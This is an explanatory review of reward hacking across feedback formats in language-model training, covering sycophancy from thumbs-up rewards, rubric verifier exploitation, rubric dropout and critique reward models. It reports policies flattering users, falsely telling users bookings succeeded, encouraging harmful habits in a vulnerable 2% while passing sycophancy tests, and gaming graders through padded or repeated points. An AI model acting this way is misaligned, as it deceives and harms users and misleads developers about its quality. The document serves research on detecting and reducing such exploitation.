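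Researchers trained policies to find errors in a group of five preference models, using disagreement among the models as a guide. Of the comparisons the trained policies produced, 9.6% had both high disagreement and a wrong verdict, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies. Another AI model supplied the correct verdicts. This kind of search could help developers choose which comparisons to send to annotators, but the researchers haven't tested whether the extra labels make a preference model harder to exploit.

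### Approval of single responses

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, so a policy can earn one by pleasing the user instead of helping. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of several changes, which also included updates to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

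Suppose, for example, that flattery lowers the main reward by 1 and raises the approval reward by 2. A policy gains from flattery once the weight on approval exceeds half the weight on the main reward, so a small change in the weights can reverse the policy's behaviour even if neither reward changes.

The case doesn't show that comparisons would have been safer, because the user trials that had looked promising also tracked preferences between responses shown side by side. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before launch and gave more weight to users' reactions. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed to the model's behaviour without a version trained on everything except the clicks.

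Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested this kind of reward in simulations where other language models played the users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on good and bad ratings of single conversations. In one task, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to encouragement.

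In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else, so it could gain reward from the 2% with little penalty from the rest. If it couldn't tell users apart, it would have had to treat everyone the same, and harmful encouragement would have increased its average reward only if the 2% rewarded it more than 49 times as strongly as the other 98% punished it.

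Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. This difference comes from who gives the feedback rather than its format, so a policy could target users just as easily if they compared two answers in their own conversations.

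Standard safety checks missed much of the problem. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. The experiments used small models and simulated users, so they don't show how often real users reward such behaviour, but they do show that a policy can learn it even when few users reward it.

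### The weakest attribute in a weighted sum

When a reward model combines attribute scores in a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another. A policy can therefore gain most from the attribute that the reward model scores least accurately, even if that attribute has a small weight. This weakens the argument in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that scoring several attributes forces a policy to improve all of them.

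Take the HelpSteer2 weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. Suppose true quality on each attribute has a variance of 1, and the reward model's errors have a variance of 0.25 for the first two attributes and 4 for coherence. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, selecting responses for a high total divides the gain in proportion to each part's weighted variance:

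| Source of the gain in total reward | Weighted variance | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement in the three attributes | 1.27 | 54% |
| Errors about helpfulness and correctness | 0.27 | 11% |
| Errors about coherence | 0.81 | 35% |

Coherence has less than a quarter of the total weight, but errors in scoring it account for more than a third of the gain. If the developer lowered the weight, that share would shrink, but so would the incentive to write coherently.

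Reward models that score each quality separately at least make exploitation easier to see. If the coherence score rises while people find the answers no more coherent, the developer knows which output to fix, whereas an overall comparison score wouldn't show which quality was misjudged.

### Training comparisons and attributes together

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* also tested whether attribute ratings protect a reward model trained on comparisons. The network had two outputs: a single score trained on about 80,000 comparisons and a set of attribute scores trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. The only rated responses used were those that also appeared in the comparison data, so joint training added labels but no new responses.

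Small policies were optimised in two tests, one using best-of-n with up to 405 samples and the other using reinforcement learning. The prompts came from a different dataset than the reward models' training data, and a larger reward model measured true quality. Earlier methods for reducing reward hacking each failed one of the two tests. One held up in reinforcement learning but got worse under best-of-n, and another did the opposite.

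Training the two reward models separately and combining their scores worked well in reinforcement learning, but in the best-of-n test it did worse than the comparison model alone. The researchers blame the attribute model, which had too little good data. Joint training gave the best results in both tests.

The single score from the jointly trained network worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. So the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing what the shared network learned, and a developer could collect them for training without using a weighted sum as the reward.

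This is evidence that the choice of labels can reduce how much a policy exploits its reward model. But the joint model learned from more labels than the comparison model, so the advantage may come from the extra labels rather than from combining formats. The larger reward model that measured quality also learned from preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' biases.

### Errors in applying a rubric

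Under a rubric, a policy can exploit mistakes by the verifier, the LLM judge that checks the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al.) measured this with Qwen2.5 7B, trained on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

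Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. The table shows the weighted share of those criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier.

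The percentages could have risen even if the policy was exploiting the verifier no more than before. Suppose the verifier wrongly credits five new criteria in every interval, while the number of real improvements falls from eight to three as training slows. The share of wrong credits would then rise from 38% to 63%.

Other results make exploitation the better explanation. The weak verifier's scores kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

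The wrong credits fell into three types of similar size:

| Type of failure | Share | Example for the *Frankenstein* question |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the author and the year, and the response names only Shelley |
| The verifier credits something the response never states | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that the 1831 edition was revised, and the response only mentions both dates |
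| The verifier matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the year of first publication, and the response gives the year of a later edition |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. In this experiment, a stronger verifier gave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but they were of much the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first type, though the experiment did not test this.

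### Doing well on the wrong rubric

A policy can also follow a rubric correctly and still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy before and after training with the strong verifier. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

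The rubrics rewarded this because most of their criteria required something to be present. These presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that required the judge to verify a fact or that penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added about 13 percentage points to the reward and the fall subtracted about 0.2.

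It is easy to list facts that a good medical answer should include but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. Adding more negative criteria might help, but only against failures that someone had anticipated. The analysis is also correlational, since the researchers did not retrain policies with different proportions of positive and negative criteria.

Length bias is unlikely to explain why the LLM judges preferred the untrained model, because such judges usually favour longer answers and its answers were shorter. But no doctors or patients compared the two models' answers. The trained policy also improved on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Those rubrics also give most of their weight to presence criteria, so they may miss the same faults, but some of the added detail could still be medically useful.

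### Changing the rubric during or before training

Criteria should be harder for a policy to exploit if they vary during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt in that step get the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked them on new questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy.

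| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubric, the score Claude gave the medical policy peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. This is the over-optimisation curve again, with a rubric in place of a learned reward model. Dropout softened the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late result with dropout. But a developer needs the expensive judge, or some other reliable signal, to know when to stop.

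On average, dropout rewards the same criteria as the full rubric. It mainly makes the reward less dependable for a response that does well on only one criterion. Duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria measure the same quality and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A second version drops similar criteria as a group, which raises this to 50%. Neither version can reward a quality that the rubric doesn't mention.

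*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing rubric criteria before training. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In the paper's example, a rubric requires the response to name the capital of France, and the attacking response names Paris but places it in Asia.

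Across nine sets of test comparisons, the revised rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. The approach should catch faults that a language model can invent and recognise, but it is less likely to catch those that only an expert, or a policy after long training, would find.

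### Critiques that match the reference too well

A model rewarded for its written critiques can exploit that reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a generative reward model for making the same points as a human critic, and they describe two examples of this from their training runs.

The first training reward measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, because extra points can never lower recall and might match one of the human's. The reward rose, but the model got worse at choosing between responses.

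The F1 score, which discourages extra points, was then used instead. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating the same criticisms, and its answers became very long. The reward for good critiques rose while the model's choices became less accurate.

The paper doesn't explain why repetition increased the reward, but a judge that counts repeated points separately would have this effect. Suppose a human makes three points, and the model makes two of them along with four others. Its F1 score is 0.44, below the bonus threshold of 0.5. If it states each correct point three times and the judge counts all six, the score rises to 0.63. The researchers responded by instructing the judge to check for repetition first.

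The model that predicted the bonus when there was no human critique became less accurate as the critic's writing changed, unless the researchers kept updating it on new critiques. The same should apply to other reward models, although updating them requires new human judgments or a reliable substitute.

In both cases, the model being trained was the critic, not a chatbot that answers users. The paper gives no figures on how often the two problems occurred. A chatbot trained against such a critic could still exploit the critic's errors, including any failure to flag faults that human critics tend not to mention.

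### What a matched test would need

These experiments differ in their models, prompts, judges and measures of true quality, so their results can't be used to rank the formats. A 22-point fall under rubrics, for example, is not on the same scale as a fall in a learned gold score under comparisons. None of the language model studies above collected several formats on the same responses and then tracked policies from light to heavy optimisation against each one.

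The closest experiments all have limitations. The best-of-64 test by Bansal and colleagues used a single level of optimisation, so it can't show where quality peaks. The simulation by Metz and colleagues matched its feedback exactly but used control tasks and contained no human errors. The joint training experiment varied the strength of optimisation but added labels instead of replacing one format with another.

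A decisive test would have the same people judge the same responses in each format, with equal time or money spent on each. Researchers would train reward models of the same size, one for each format, apply best-of-n with increasing n, and measure the quality of the selected answers in a way that doesn't favour one format. If format affects only the type of failure, quality should peak at similar levels across formats, but the selected answers should go wrong in different ways.

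High accuracy on held-out judgments does not guarantee that a reward model will resist exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' verifier agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria, but the policy trained with it still lost to the untrained model when the judges did not use the rubric. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, but those reward models all learned from comparisons by one gold model.
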